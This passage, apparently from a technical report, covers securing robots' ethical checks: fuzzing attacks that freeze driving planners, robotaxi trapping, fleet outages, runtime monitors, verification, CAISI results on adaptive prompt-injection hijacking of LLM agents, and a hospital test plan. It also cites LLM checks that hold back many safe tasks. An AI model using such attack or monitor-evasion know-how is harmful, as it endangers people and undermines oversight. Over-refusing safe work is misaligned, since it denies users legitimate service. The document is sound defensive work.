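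The researchers' program, PlanFuzz, used fuzzing, or running software on many automatically varied inputs to find ones it handles badly. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes and similar errors, but a planner can stop a car for no good reason without producing one. The researchers therefore wrote "planning invariants", which define when the planner should keep to its decision. For example, objects entirely outside a clear lane shouldn't stop a car from driving along it.

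PlanFuzz placed objects that satisfied an invariant, ran the planner and measured how close the planner's code came to changing the decision. It kept the most promising arrangements, varied them and tried again. Wan and colleagues applied it to three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine previously unknown flaws. Seven could stop a car permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. From a suitable starting scene, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. A standard fuzzer found none of them in 24 hours.

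In one simulation, a car running Autoware stopped on an empty road because of boxes on either side of it, and was still there half an hour later. Autoware required 1.2 metres of clearance on each side, so a car just over 2 metres wide needed about 4.5 metres between objects, which is wider than a typical lane. In another simulation, Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because it had mistaken bicycles parked off the road for traffic that had arrived first.

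The researchers also drove a real car by hand past a box and a bin in a car park. When they ran Autoware's software on the sensor recordings, the software produced a stop decision for every frame.

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. The other eight come from cautious margins and assumptions, so they are harder to repair. Reducing Autoware's margin would prevent the false stop, but might cause a real collision. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows, which seems sensible because a car at walking pace needs less room. They also warn that an unnecessary stop can be dangerous, for example on a motorway exit or in front of a fire station.

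These flaws were in open-source software from several years ago, so they don't show how easily somebody could stop a current robotaxi. PlanFuzz also can't prove that a planner has no such flaws.

### Playing chicken with a car that always yields

People can find out that a car is cautious without using any software. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Even when pedestrians have priority, they usually give way to human drivers, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted.

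The reasoning can be written as an inequality. If g is what a pedestrian gains by crossing now, L is the loss from being hit and p is the probability that the car won't stop, then crossing is worthwhile when:

g > p × L

If being hit is a million times worse than waiting, a pedestrian should cross only if the chance of being hit is below one in a million. A reliably cautious car could bring the chance below that level if it has enough distance to brake. Pedestrians would then have a reason to step out whenever they liked, and even to act unpredictably.

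Millard-Ball was writing about city traffic, and suggests that planners could either fence pedestrians in or create more streets for them. But the same inequality applies to somebody who wants to trap a car, and several people have since done so:

- In 2023, activists in San Francisco ran a campaign to immobilise robotaxis with traffic cones, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, according to KQED.
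- In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a video of a man jumping in front of a Tesla Cybercab. The car stopped on every occasion, and a driver got stuck behind it.
- In November 2026, police and company officials said that a man in Denver had been trapping Waymos and throwing eggs at them, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

The case of the trapped passenger is the most troubling because the car's caution protected her harassers and left her trapped. A human driver might have edged forward to make them move. But if a car pushed through people whenever its passenger reported a threat, a malicious passenger could use a false report to drive it into a crowd. It would be safer for the car to reverse or turn away where the road is clear, keep its doors locked and call the police.

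### Attacks and outages

In July 2025, the "tech prankster" Riley Walz gathered 50 people on a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered Waymos at once. Nobody got in, and SFist (2025) reports that each person paid $5, or $250 in total. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) reports that the resulting pile-up made Waymo disable rides until the next morning. This was a deliberate attack on availability, but it exploited the booking system rather than the cars' caution.

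The larger stoppages of 2025 and 2026 seem to have resulted from outages. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

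Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymos blocked traffic in the same city on 4 July 2026 after running out of charge.

The stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 is the closest of these to a fleet-wide fail-stop. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road, and that the police blamed a "system failure". Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, including on elevated roads. The police said nobody was injured, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions.

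*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, attributes the stoppage to a loss of contact with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a policy of stopping on the spot. That would explain why so many cars stopped together. But Baidu had still not published the specific cause when service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months.

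These outages show what an attacker could achieve by reproducing the same conditions, though none of them is evidence that somebody can stop a fleet at will. They also show that a city can suffer badly when only part of a fleet stops. Caixin Global puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars, so stopping roughly one in ten may have been enough to cause the disruption there.

### Two stops a day, or a thousand at once

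A low rate of false stops can hide this danger. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for 20 hours a day, and each makes one false stop per 10,000 hours:

1,000 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 2 stops a day

If a crew takes half an hour to clear each car, the company needs one hour of work a day. But if an attacker triggered the same stop in all 1,000 cars at once, clearing them would take 500 hours of work. That would keep 20 crews busy for 25 hours, assuming they could get through the traffic.

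The average does not predict this because the stops are not always independent. Boxes beside a road affect only the cars that pass them, but a blocked server or a malicious command can affect the whole fleet at once. Designers should consider how many machines a single event could stop, as well as how often each one stops by accident.

### Reduced service instead of a full stop

A machine whose ethical check is in doubt can enter a degraded mode, in which it does less but keeps its essential protections, instead of stopping dead or carrying on as usual. A car might refuse new passengers, slow down and park at the next safe place. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had its cars pull over and then returned them to their depots in waves.

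A degraded mode must work without whatever has failed. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 requires a driving system to take reasonable action using its local systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This seems to be the right lesson from Wuhan, whatever the cause turns out to be.

Attackers may also trigger a degraded mode on purpose, so the mode mustn't give them anything they want. For example, if the mode saved computing power by switching off the rule about refusals, an attacker could remove that rule by overloading the computer.

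### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, is a form of runtime assurance. A monitor hands control to a much simpler, verified controller when the complex one that normally runs the machine is about to make it unsafe.

The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. If the simple controller can only brake, a car needs this much distance to stop:

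d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, d is about 23 metres at 50 kilometres an hour and 7.5 metres at 25. At 50 kilometres an hour, the monitor must therefore hand over control at least 23 metres from an obstacle.

The design suits an ethical check because the machine can stay safe even if an attacker controls the complex software. But Sha and colleagues were mainly concerned with faults, so designers who expect attackers should put the monitor and the simple controller on a separate processor with its own distance sensor. An attacker can still force the handover by making the complex controller drive badly, and the car then brakes and remains stopped.

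Keeping the second controller simple also limits what it can do. Braking in a straight line is fairly easy to verify, but pulling over is much harder because the car has to find a space, check for cyclists and perhaps cross a lane. Designers may have to accept a less thoroughly verified controller because pulling over is safer than braking in traffic.

### Limits that are always on

A limit on speed or force offers an attacker no trigger because it doesn't wait for anything to go wrong. The energy of a moving part is:

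E = ½ × m × v²

A robot arm with a moving mass of 20 kilograms carries 10 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second but only about 0.6 joules at a quarter of that speed. Limiting its force with a small motor is better still, because no software change can make the motor stronger.

This protection requires the arm to work slowly all the time, and a slow arm can still injure someone if it is holding a blade. A car can't rely on such limits in the same way, because any speed useful on an open road is enough to kill.

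### Emergency stops and who may press them

Anyone standing next to a dangerous machine should be able to stop it without a password. A remote stop needs more protection because one person could use it against many machines. The missing login on the Vision 60 robot exposed its emergency stop to this kind of misuse. Remote stop commands therefore need a signature and, as in attestation, a new number each time so that an old command cannot be reused.

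Signatures don't prevent jamming. A jammer can keep a machine moving if the machine stops only on command, and can stop one that moves only while it receives a steady "all clear" signal. The better choice depends on which result is worse. A robot arm that works near people should need the steady signal, while a car on a motorway probably shouldn't stop in its lane whenever it loses one.

Restarting a machine should require more authority than stopping it, because a stranger who restarts a warehouse arm might injure a worker reaching inside, whereas stopping it would delay the owner's work. The stop also has to leave the machine in a safe position. Cutting an arm's power could make it drop its load, so it needs brakes that lock when the power goes off.

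### Asking a person for help

Human assistants can resolve situations that a cautious planner can't, such as boxes beside an empty road. But an attacker can overload them too. If 1,000 cars ask for help at once, and 20 assistants spend three minutes on each request, the last car waits two and a half hours. The San Francisco backlog was a similar overload, although no attacker caused it.

Handling each request separately can make the jam worse. Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so assistants may need to move them in a particular order. Assistants also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck among traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. It asked for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

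A remote assistant who sees only the car's camera images may be fooled by the same false pedestrian as the car. If assistants can override the ethical check, an attacker who takes over an assistant's account can override it too. It is safer to let assistants choose only among actions that the check has already approved. FintecDaily quotes a passenger in Wuhan whose screen promised staff within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger called customer service and was told to get out. The door still opened. Passengers should always be able to get out without a network connection.

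### The attack on a safety system

The malware known as Triton is good evidence that attackers will target fallback systems as well as the main software. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the Triconex safety controllers, whose job was to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous. Triton could reprogram these controllers, so an attacker could have stopped them from responding in an emergency or made them shut the plant down for no reason.

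The intruders were discovered because some controllers detected an inconsistency in their own code and shut down part of the plant (a fail-stop), which led the owner to investigate. A fail-open system might have kept the plant running with corrupted protection. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes.

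This was one attack on an industrial plant, and the US government later linked it to a Russian state research institute. Most robot owners won't face such capable attackers. But these attackers worked hard to reach the last line of defence, so a robot's simple controller and emergency stop need at least as much protection as its planner. A physical switch helps only if staff check its position.

### A car, a care robot and a warehouse arm

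The right response depends on what happens when the machine stops, so one rule won't suit every machine.

| Machine | It can't confirm that its rules are approved | It detects that somebody has changed its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Finish the trip while its last approval is valid, then park | Hand over to the separate controller, which parks or brakes |
| Care robot | Stop giving medicine, but keep calling nurses | Lower anyone it is supporting, alert a nurse and shut down |
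| Warehouse arm | Halt when its last approval expires | Halt at once and hold its load |

A car shouldn't keep driving normally when its ethical check fails, but stopping in a live lane can also kill people. It should therefore have enough independent software to get out of traffic, and brake in its lane only when it can't. Its approvals should expire at different times from those of other cars, so that blocking the server doesn't stop the whole fleet at once.

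The care robot needs a different response for each task. A late pill is usually less dangerous than the wrong one, and a nurse can bring it, so giving medicine should be fail-stop. But the robot should not stop while supporting a resident's weight, because the resident could fall. Low limits on force and speed should apply to every task, and the call button should have its own circuit. The home also needs enough staff to manage without the robot, or staff will be tempted to bypass the check, much as they might override a guardrail that blocks too many safe requests.

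Fail-stop is easiest to justify for the warehouse arm. If it halts with its brakes locked, the main loss is money, and workers can walk away from it. An attacker might still stop a whole warehouse to demand a ransom, so the arm should be able to verify its rules locally, without constant access to the maker's cloud. Where people work beside it, it should also have a speed limit that nobody can raise remotely.

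## Testing whether the protection holds

Suppose a hospital is buying a robot that carries medicines and blood samples between wards. Its maker has signed the rules, added a guardrail, put the robot's speed limit on a separate processor and decided what the robot will do when it loses its connection. The hospital still has to find out whether these measures would stop an attacker.

The hospital needs attack tests as well as a mathematical proof, because the proof can cover every case only for the program and assumptions it describes. The tests can use the real robot, but they cover only the attacks that the testers think of and have time to try.

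### Proving that an ethical check chooses correctly

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified a version of the 2014 Bristol robots' ethical check, which they call a consequence engine. They used a model checker, a tool that searches every possible run of a program for one that breaks a stated property.

Like the ethical layer, the engine scores the predicted outcomes of each action, but here higher scores are worse. In one example, being safe scores 0, a collision scores 4 and falling into a hole scores 10. The engine keeps only the actions with the lowest total score for the human, then chooses among them based on what would happen to the robot.

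Dennis and colleagues gave the engine four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the human collides with something, the robot falls or the robot collides with something. This makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and the model checker explored them all. A few hundred laboratory runs would have covered less than 1% of them.

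The main property they proved can be written in the same notation as RoboGuard's requirements, with ∧ for "and":

G (chosen(a₁) ∧ falls(a₁) → falls(a₂) ∧ falls(a₃) ∧ falls(a₄))

Here falls(a) means that the engine predicts the human will fall if the robot takes action a. The engine chooses an action with a predicted fall only if every alternative also has one. This follows from the example scores, where an action scores at most 4 for the human if the engine predicts no fall and at least 10 if it predicts one.

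### Why the human can still fall

The property concerns only what the engine predicts. If an attacker hides the human from the robot's sensors, the engine predicts that no action will lead to a fall. It can then let the human walk into the hole without violating the property.

The proof also applies only to the code that the model checker examined. If an intruder swapped the scores for falling and being safe, the engine would prefer actions that let the human fall. Running the model checker on the altered code would reveal the swap, but the original proof would not. The maker therefore needs attestation to show that the robot is running the verified version. Dennis and colleagues had to rewrite the engine in a language that their tools could check, so strictly speaking their proof doesn't cover the program on the original robots either.

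A robot with true beliefs and unaltered code may still fail to keep a human safe. Dennis and colleagues also simulated a robot and two humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, it would never come to believe that the human had fallen in. Yet the second human fell in with a probability of 71.9%, because the robot's first move took it to a far corner, with the hole between it and that human.

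The engine looks only one action ahead, so it doesn't avoid places from which it will be unable to help. An attacker could exploit this by sending the robot on an errand to the wrong end of a ward.

The proof also cannot show that the engine's priorities are right. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" for checking them, which compares a machine's choices with those an ethicist would make in the same dilemmas.

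### Proofs that include an attacker

Dennis has since worked on verification that puts an attacker into the model. Hussain, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Tree to Model Checker*, start from CAPEC, a public catalogue of 558 attack patterns. They rewrite each pattern as a logical rule that states what the attacker needs and what the attack achieves. Their rule for falsifying content is:

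CanModify(a, r) ∧ Carries(c, r) ∧ ¬Authenticated(c) → IntegrityViolated(r)

An attacker can corrupt information if they can modify it and the channel carrying it has no authentication. Hussain and colleagues apply this rule to a spacecraft that uses a camera to dock with another. Their software checks whether the rule's conditions hold under each combination of defences. The attack works when the camera channel has no authentication. When authentication is switched on, the software reports that the attack is blocked and identifies the condition responsible. It also generates a model of the attacker, so that a model checker can look for unsafe behaviour when the attacker and spacecraft interact.

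This is still a research preview, and most of the evaluation has yet to be done. Only 349 of the catalogue's patterns list both the prerequisites and consequences that a rule needs.

Hussain and colleagues describe attacks as "blocked under" a particular set of defences, and never call a system "secure". Their software treats anything missing from its description of the system as false, so if the engineers forget to list a maintenance port, attacks through that port will seem impossible.

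### The helicopter with a hacked camera

Some of the best evidence for combining proofs with attacks comes from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2013, professional hackers attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and gained enough access that they could have crashed it or flown it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer around seL4, a small operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that seL4 has a machine-checked proof that one program can't alter another's data without permission.

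The attackers then tried again, with access to all the code and documentation. They had six weeks and failed, according to *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025). The defenders next gave the attackers full control of the section that ran the camera, but they still couldn't break out of that section. In February 2017, the helicopter flew safely during such an attack, with a safety pilot on board who never touched the controls.

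Mills and two co-authors work with DARPA and want the army to use these methods more widely, so they have a reason to present the results favourably. But Klein and colleagues, who helped to develop seL4, openly state that the proof doesn't cover information leaked through the timing of operations, and their analysis of a similar drone excludes radio jamming. A hacked camera section can also send false data to the rest of the aircraft, which has to check that data in some other way.

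Isolation also does little against an attacker with legitimate authority. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) describes how a compromised ground station, or a disgruntled employee who controls one, can send a drone messages that look harmless but cause unsafe behaviour. Leavens, Harrison and Joneckis (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, therefore combine seL4 with monitors that check the drone's behaviour in flight.

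For the hospital robot, a proof of this kind could show that a corrupted planner can't edit the ethical check or send commands around it, which testing alone can't do because testers can never try every possible route. But such proofs can't yet cover the planner or the recognition software, so the hospital has to test those by attacking them.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The simplest attack test uses a fixed list of attacks. It is cheap and repeatable, and it allows fair comparisons between products. But a maker can tune its defences to the list, which leaves out any new attack that a real attacker could devise after studying those defences.

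Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a software agent that used a Claude model from October 2024 to handle tasks such as email and banking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model. On the remaining tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

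Two papers from 2026 show the same pattern. *Self-Evolving Defense* describes a guard that stopped nearly all fixed attacks but failed about one time in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found that defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones, though this was on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability.

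None of those targets was a robot. In simulation, RoboGuard held up much better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.5% to 5.2% of the time, depending on how much the attacker could see. However, its 35 physical trials used only attack wording prepared in advance against the unguarded planner, so they don't show how the real robot would cope with an attacker who adapts.

Testers should use both fixed and adaptive attacks, because adaptive attacks aren't always stronger. In a robot experiment from *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a language model that revised its attacks after seeing the planner's responses succeeded in 36 of 60 attempts, a lower rate than a set of fixed attacks achieved.

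Testers should know as much as possible about the robot. Otherwise, they may spend most of the test learning what an attacker could learn over several months or buy from a former employee. Tests by uninformed outsiders are still useful for estimating how soon an opportunistic attacker with no inside knowledge might succeed, but whether the robot passes shouldn't depend on them.

Testers can reuse attacks that have worked elsewhere. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. So if the hospital robot uses a small, cheap model, attacks that have worked on stronger ones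 are a good place to start.

### Why testers need the whole robot

Testing one component alone can make a robot seem more vulnerable than it is. In the CARLA driving study, patterns that reversed a model's steering often failed to change where the car went. The *AuthGuard-R* planner produced 86 unauthorised plans across the fixed and adaptive attacks, but a separate gate blocked all of them. A hospital that saw only the planner's results would probably reject the robot.

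It can also make a robot seem safer than it is. A talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) warned that each component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable. The hospital robot's planner might correctly send it through a doorway, and its check might correctly stop it when the connection fails, but together they could leave it blocking a fire exit.

Component tests are the quickest way to find out why something failed, but the decision to buy a robot should depend on what the complete robot does.

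### What 35 failed attacks can show

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a test with no successes would be less than 5% likely.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence |
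|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 86 | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

RoboGuard's 35 physical trials are thus compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 8.2%. The upper limit is 3.4% for the 86 plans that the *AuthGuard-R* gate blocked. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes. One success in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

These limits assume that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. RoboGuard's physical trials consisted of seven harmful behaviours, each worded in five ways. If a guardrail blocks one wording of an instruction to drive into a person, it will probably block the other four. In the extreme case where all five wordings of each behaviour succeed or fail together, there are effectively only seven trials, and the limit rises to 34.8%.

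The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of wordings for each behaviour, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.5, the 35 trials give about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the limit is about 23%. This limit applies only to behaviours like the seven tested, so it does not cover, for example, giving a patient the wrong medicine.

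CAISI's results show how much attempts can depend on one another. Five attacks, each with a different harmful goal, succeeded 57% of the time on average when tried once and 80% when tried 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average rose less than that because the model resisted some of the attacks far better than others. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each harmful task separately.

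A real attacker also has no reason to stop after a failure. If varied attacks each have a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then repeat the successful attack on every robot with the same software. Testers should also repeat each successful attack, perhaps 20 times, and report the highest success rate along with the average. After the maker fixes the flaw, testers should start a new count with new attacks, since the maker may have blocked only the wording that worked.

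### A test plan for the hospital robot

The hospital could ask for one test of each security property and another to check that the robot is still useful. The numbers below are starting points, and the hospital should set stricter ones wherever a failure could kill someone. Testers should use an empty ward, with soft dummies in place of patients.

| Property | Test | Pass mark | Sign of failure |
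|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the rules and weights | Change one number in each file that holds rules, weights or the code that applies them, first with the robot off and then while it is running | For every file, the robot stays in its dock or stops delivering within a minute | It makes a delivery under altered rules |
| Integrity of the world model | Put a cut-out of a person in its path, with a dummy standing nearby, in 300 different scenes | It never comes within half a metre of the dummy, and calls for help within two minutes if it is stuck | It swerves towards the dummy, or waits without telling anyone |
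| Complete mediation | Send a small, harmless movement command by every route to the motors, including maintenance tools | The robot never moves without a matching approval from the check | A wheel turns and the check has no record of it |
| Isolation of the check from the planner | Give testers full control of the planner, and let them propose 300 varied dangerous actions and adapt to each verdict | No dangerous action reaches the motors | An action gets through, or the check's settings change |
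| Authorised and reversible changes | Reinstall a genuine old version with a known flaw, then ask staff to undo a bad update | The robot rejects every withdrawn version, and staff restore a good one within an hour | It starts with the old version |
| Availability | Cut the connection in a corridor, in a lift and in a fire doorway | It always clears the way, and parks before its last approval expires | It blocks the doorway, or keeps delivering after the approval expires |
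| A trustworthy record | Let testers who control the robot's computer stage an attack and delete an hour of records | An outsider notices the deletion and reconstructs the hour from a copy kept elsewhere | The record looks complete |
| Usefulness | Run 300 ordinary deliveries with the same software and settings | At least 292 arrive | The robot passes the other tests by refusing or stopping |

The hospital shouldn't average these results. A robot that passes seven tests but accepts altered rules has failed, because an attacker would exploit that weakness.

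The tests need different amounts of repetition. A signature check should give the same answer every time, so a few attempts on every file are enough. Perception and language are much less predictable, so they need hundreds of varied attempts. Three hundred runs of ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which is reasonable for a machine that will work among patients for years. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% would take 500 hours, and testers would have to do most of that in simulation, so the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

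Without the last row, a robot that never left its dock could pass nearly every other test. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. Some language-model checks authorised no more unsafe tasks than the system under test, but they held back so many safe ones that they were impractical.

The test also needs enough safe tasks. RoboGuard's physical test included ten, and the robot completed them all, but by the same arithmetic it could still fail up to 26% of them in wider use. Completing 292 out of 300 deliveries, the pass mark, would show with 95% confidence that the hospital robot completes at least 95% of its deliveries. The test should include crowded corridors, wet floors and people who ask the robot for directions, since a cautious robot is most likely to give up in these conditions. Testers should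 also mix the deliveries with the attacks, so that the maker can't change the settings between them to make the robot look both safe and useful.

The results apply only to the version the hospital tested. If the maker replaces the planner's language model, the testers should repeat the ordinary deliveries and the attacks on the planner, because the new model may refuse different requests or be vulnerable to different wording. If the maker changes the ethical rules, it should run the model checker again before signing the update.

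## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility after an attack

The hospital's tests can't oblige the maker to repair the robot in later years or to admit that somebody has hacked it. Winfield concluded on Robohub in 2018 that guaranteeing the security of ethical robots is "beyond the scope of engineering" and needs regulation and legislation. He added that people must always be responsible for a robot's behaviour, whether or not the robot has explicit ethical rules.

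Laws can make neglecting security expensive, force makers to keep evidence and settle who pays the victims, but they can't guarantee security. Lawmakers mostly had injuries and software in mind, so these laws give ethical constraints only patchy protection.

### What the laws protect

Carmakers in many countries must follow the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Many other robots sold in the EU will come under the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) and the Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024). Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with attacks on high-risk AI systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed it.

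| Rule | Machines it covers | When it applies | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, lorries and some other road vehicles | Since July 2024 for all new vehicles in the EU | Vehicle software and functions in general |
| Machinery Regulation | Many robots, but not cars, weapons or machines built for the military or police | From 20 January 2027 | Safety functions only |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Products that connect to a device or network, except those with their own rules, such as cars and medical devices | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Software in general |
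| Article 15 of the AI Act | High-risk AI systems, but not directly those in cars or machinery | From 2 August 2028 for AI in products, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses | The AI system's behaviour in general |

These rules protect an ethical constraint only if it also counts as something else, such as a safety function or a piece of software.

Under Regulation 155, a carmaker needs a security management certificate, valid for at most three years, and an approval for each type of vehicle. The carmaker must consider a long list of threats, including stolen signing keys, blocked updates, deleted event logs and falsified settings for key functions such as the brakes. The risk weights in a driving planner would presumably count as such settings.

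The regulation is less clear about printed patterns that fool cameras. Its list includes false satellite signals and interference with sensors, but it defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a printed pattern isn't obviously a cyber threat. An approval authority could still require a defence, because makers must also consider any other relevant risk.

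Most of the engineering detail comes from the standard ISO/SAE 21434. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says the regulation's requirements map closely to this standard. The standard isn't compulsory, and the regulation mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what inspectors should know. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security company VicOne, says the regulation has applied to new types of vehicle in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

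Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 rate each threat by how feasible it is and by its effects on safety, finances, operation and privacy, but not on fairness. Suppose an intruder changes a planner's weights so that the car shifts risk from its passengers to cyclists without raising the total risk. Engineers who looked only at total expected injuries would find no effect on safety. They can avoid this mistake by rating the effect on each group of road users separately.

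It is also uncertain how long carmakers' duties last. Regulation 155 covers a type of vehicle until the last one goes out of use. But GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a document containing a request for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends.

### The care robot under EU law

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to identify the software and data critical to meeting its health and safety requirements, and to protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation also forbids any change to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the machine or its operators make the change.

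This protects the limit on a care robot's arm well, and it probably also covers the check that blocks the wrong pills. But a robot that gives the right pills to someone who has refused them may not create a hazard in the regulation's sense, so the regulation might not cover the rule about refusals.

The Cyber Resilience Act is broader in one way, because it requires makers to protect programs, commands and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised, whatever those programs do. The maker must therefore protect the rule about refusals against an intruder who tries to delete it. However, the user may be the care home, in which case the act doesn't protect residents if the manager orders the robot to ignore refusals.

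Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to protecting an ethical constraint for its own sake. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must also guard against corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These requirements would cover backdoors, many sensor attacks and the loss of the rule about refusals.

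Article 15 won't apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. The AI Act already left cars to vehicle law, and the 2026 regulation similarly leaves machinery to machinery law. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but the 2026 regulation calls the additions "health and safety requirements". The rule about refusals may gain or lose protection depending on how the Commission words these requirements. A care robot that counts as a medical device could still come under Article 15.

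### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Regulation 155. Its road-safety agency, NHTSA, publishes cybersecurity advice that carmakers don't have to follow, but it can order a recall if a flaw amounts to a safety defect. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

Two other federal rules apply to software in general. From model year 2027, the Commerce Department bans certain software with links to China or Russia from connected cars. The ban depends on who supplied the software, so it wouldn't stop an American supplier from planting a backdoor. The other rule requires makers of internet-connected medical devices, which could include some care robots, to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for dealing with security flaws.

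### The German guideline on attacks

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), a report for the German transport ministry, makes the clearest official link between ethics and security. Under the fourteenth of its twenty rules, automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable attacks, such as manipulation of the computer system, don't cause enough harm to permanently destroy people's confidence in road transport. A company that can't meet this condition shouldn't put its cars on the road, however well they drive when nobody attacks them.

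The guideline isn't law. *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, says the government followed the guideline with a call for high security standards in every function relevant to controlling the vehicle.

Public confidence is a poor measure of the attacks that matter most, because people lose confidence only when they find out about them. If an intruder made a fleet of cars pass slightly closer to cyclists, more cyclists might be hurt for years while the public still trusted the cars. A condition based on the harm, including how unfairly it falls on some people, would work better.

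### Noticing the attack and isolating the fleet

The maker of a fleet of robots has to compare each robot with its own past as well as watching the whole fleet. Suppose a maker has 1,000 care robots in service, and each hands out pills ten times a day. In normal use, one delivery in 1,000 doesn't match the pharmacy's list, so the maker sees about ten mismatches a day. If an intruder corrupts a single robot so that it gets one delivery in 50 wrong, it adds about one mismatch every five days, which nobody would notice in the fleet's total. But that robot used to have one mismatch every hundred days, so two or three in a fortnight should stand out in its own record.

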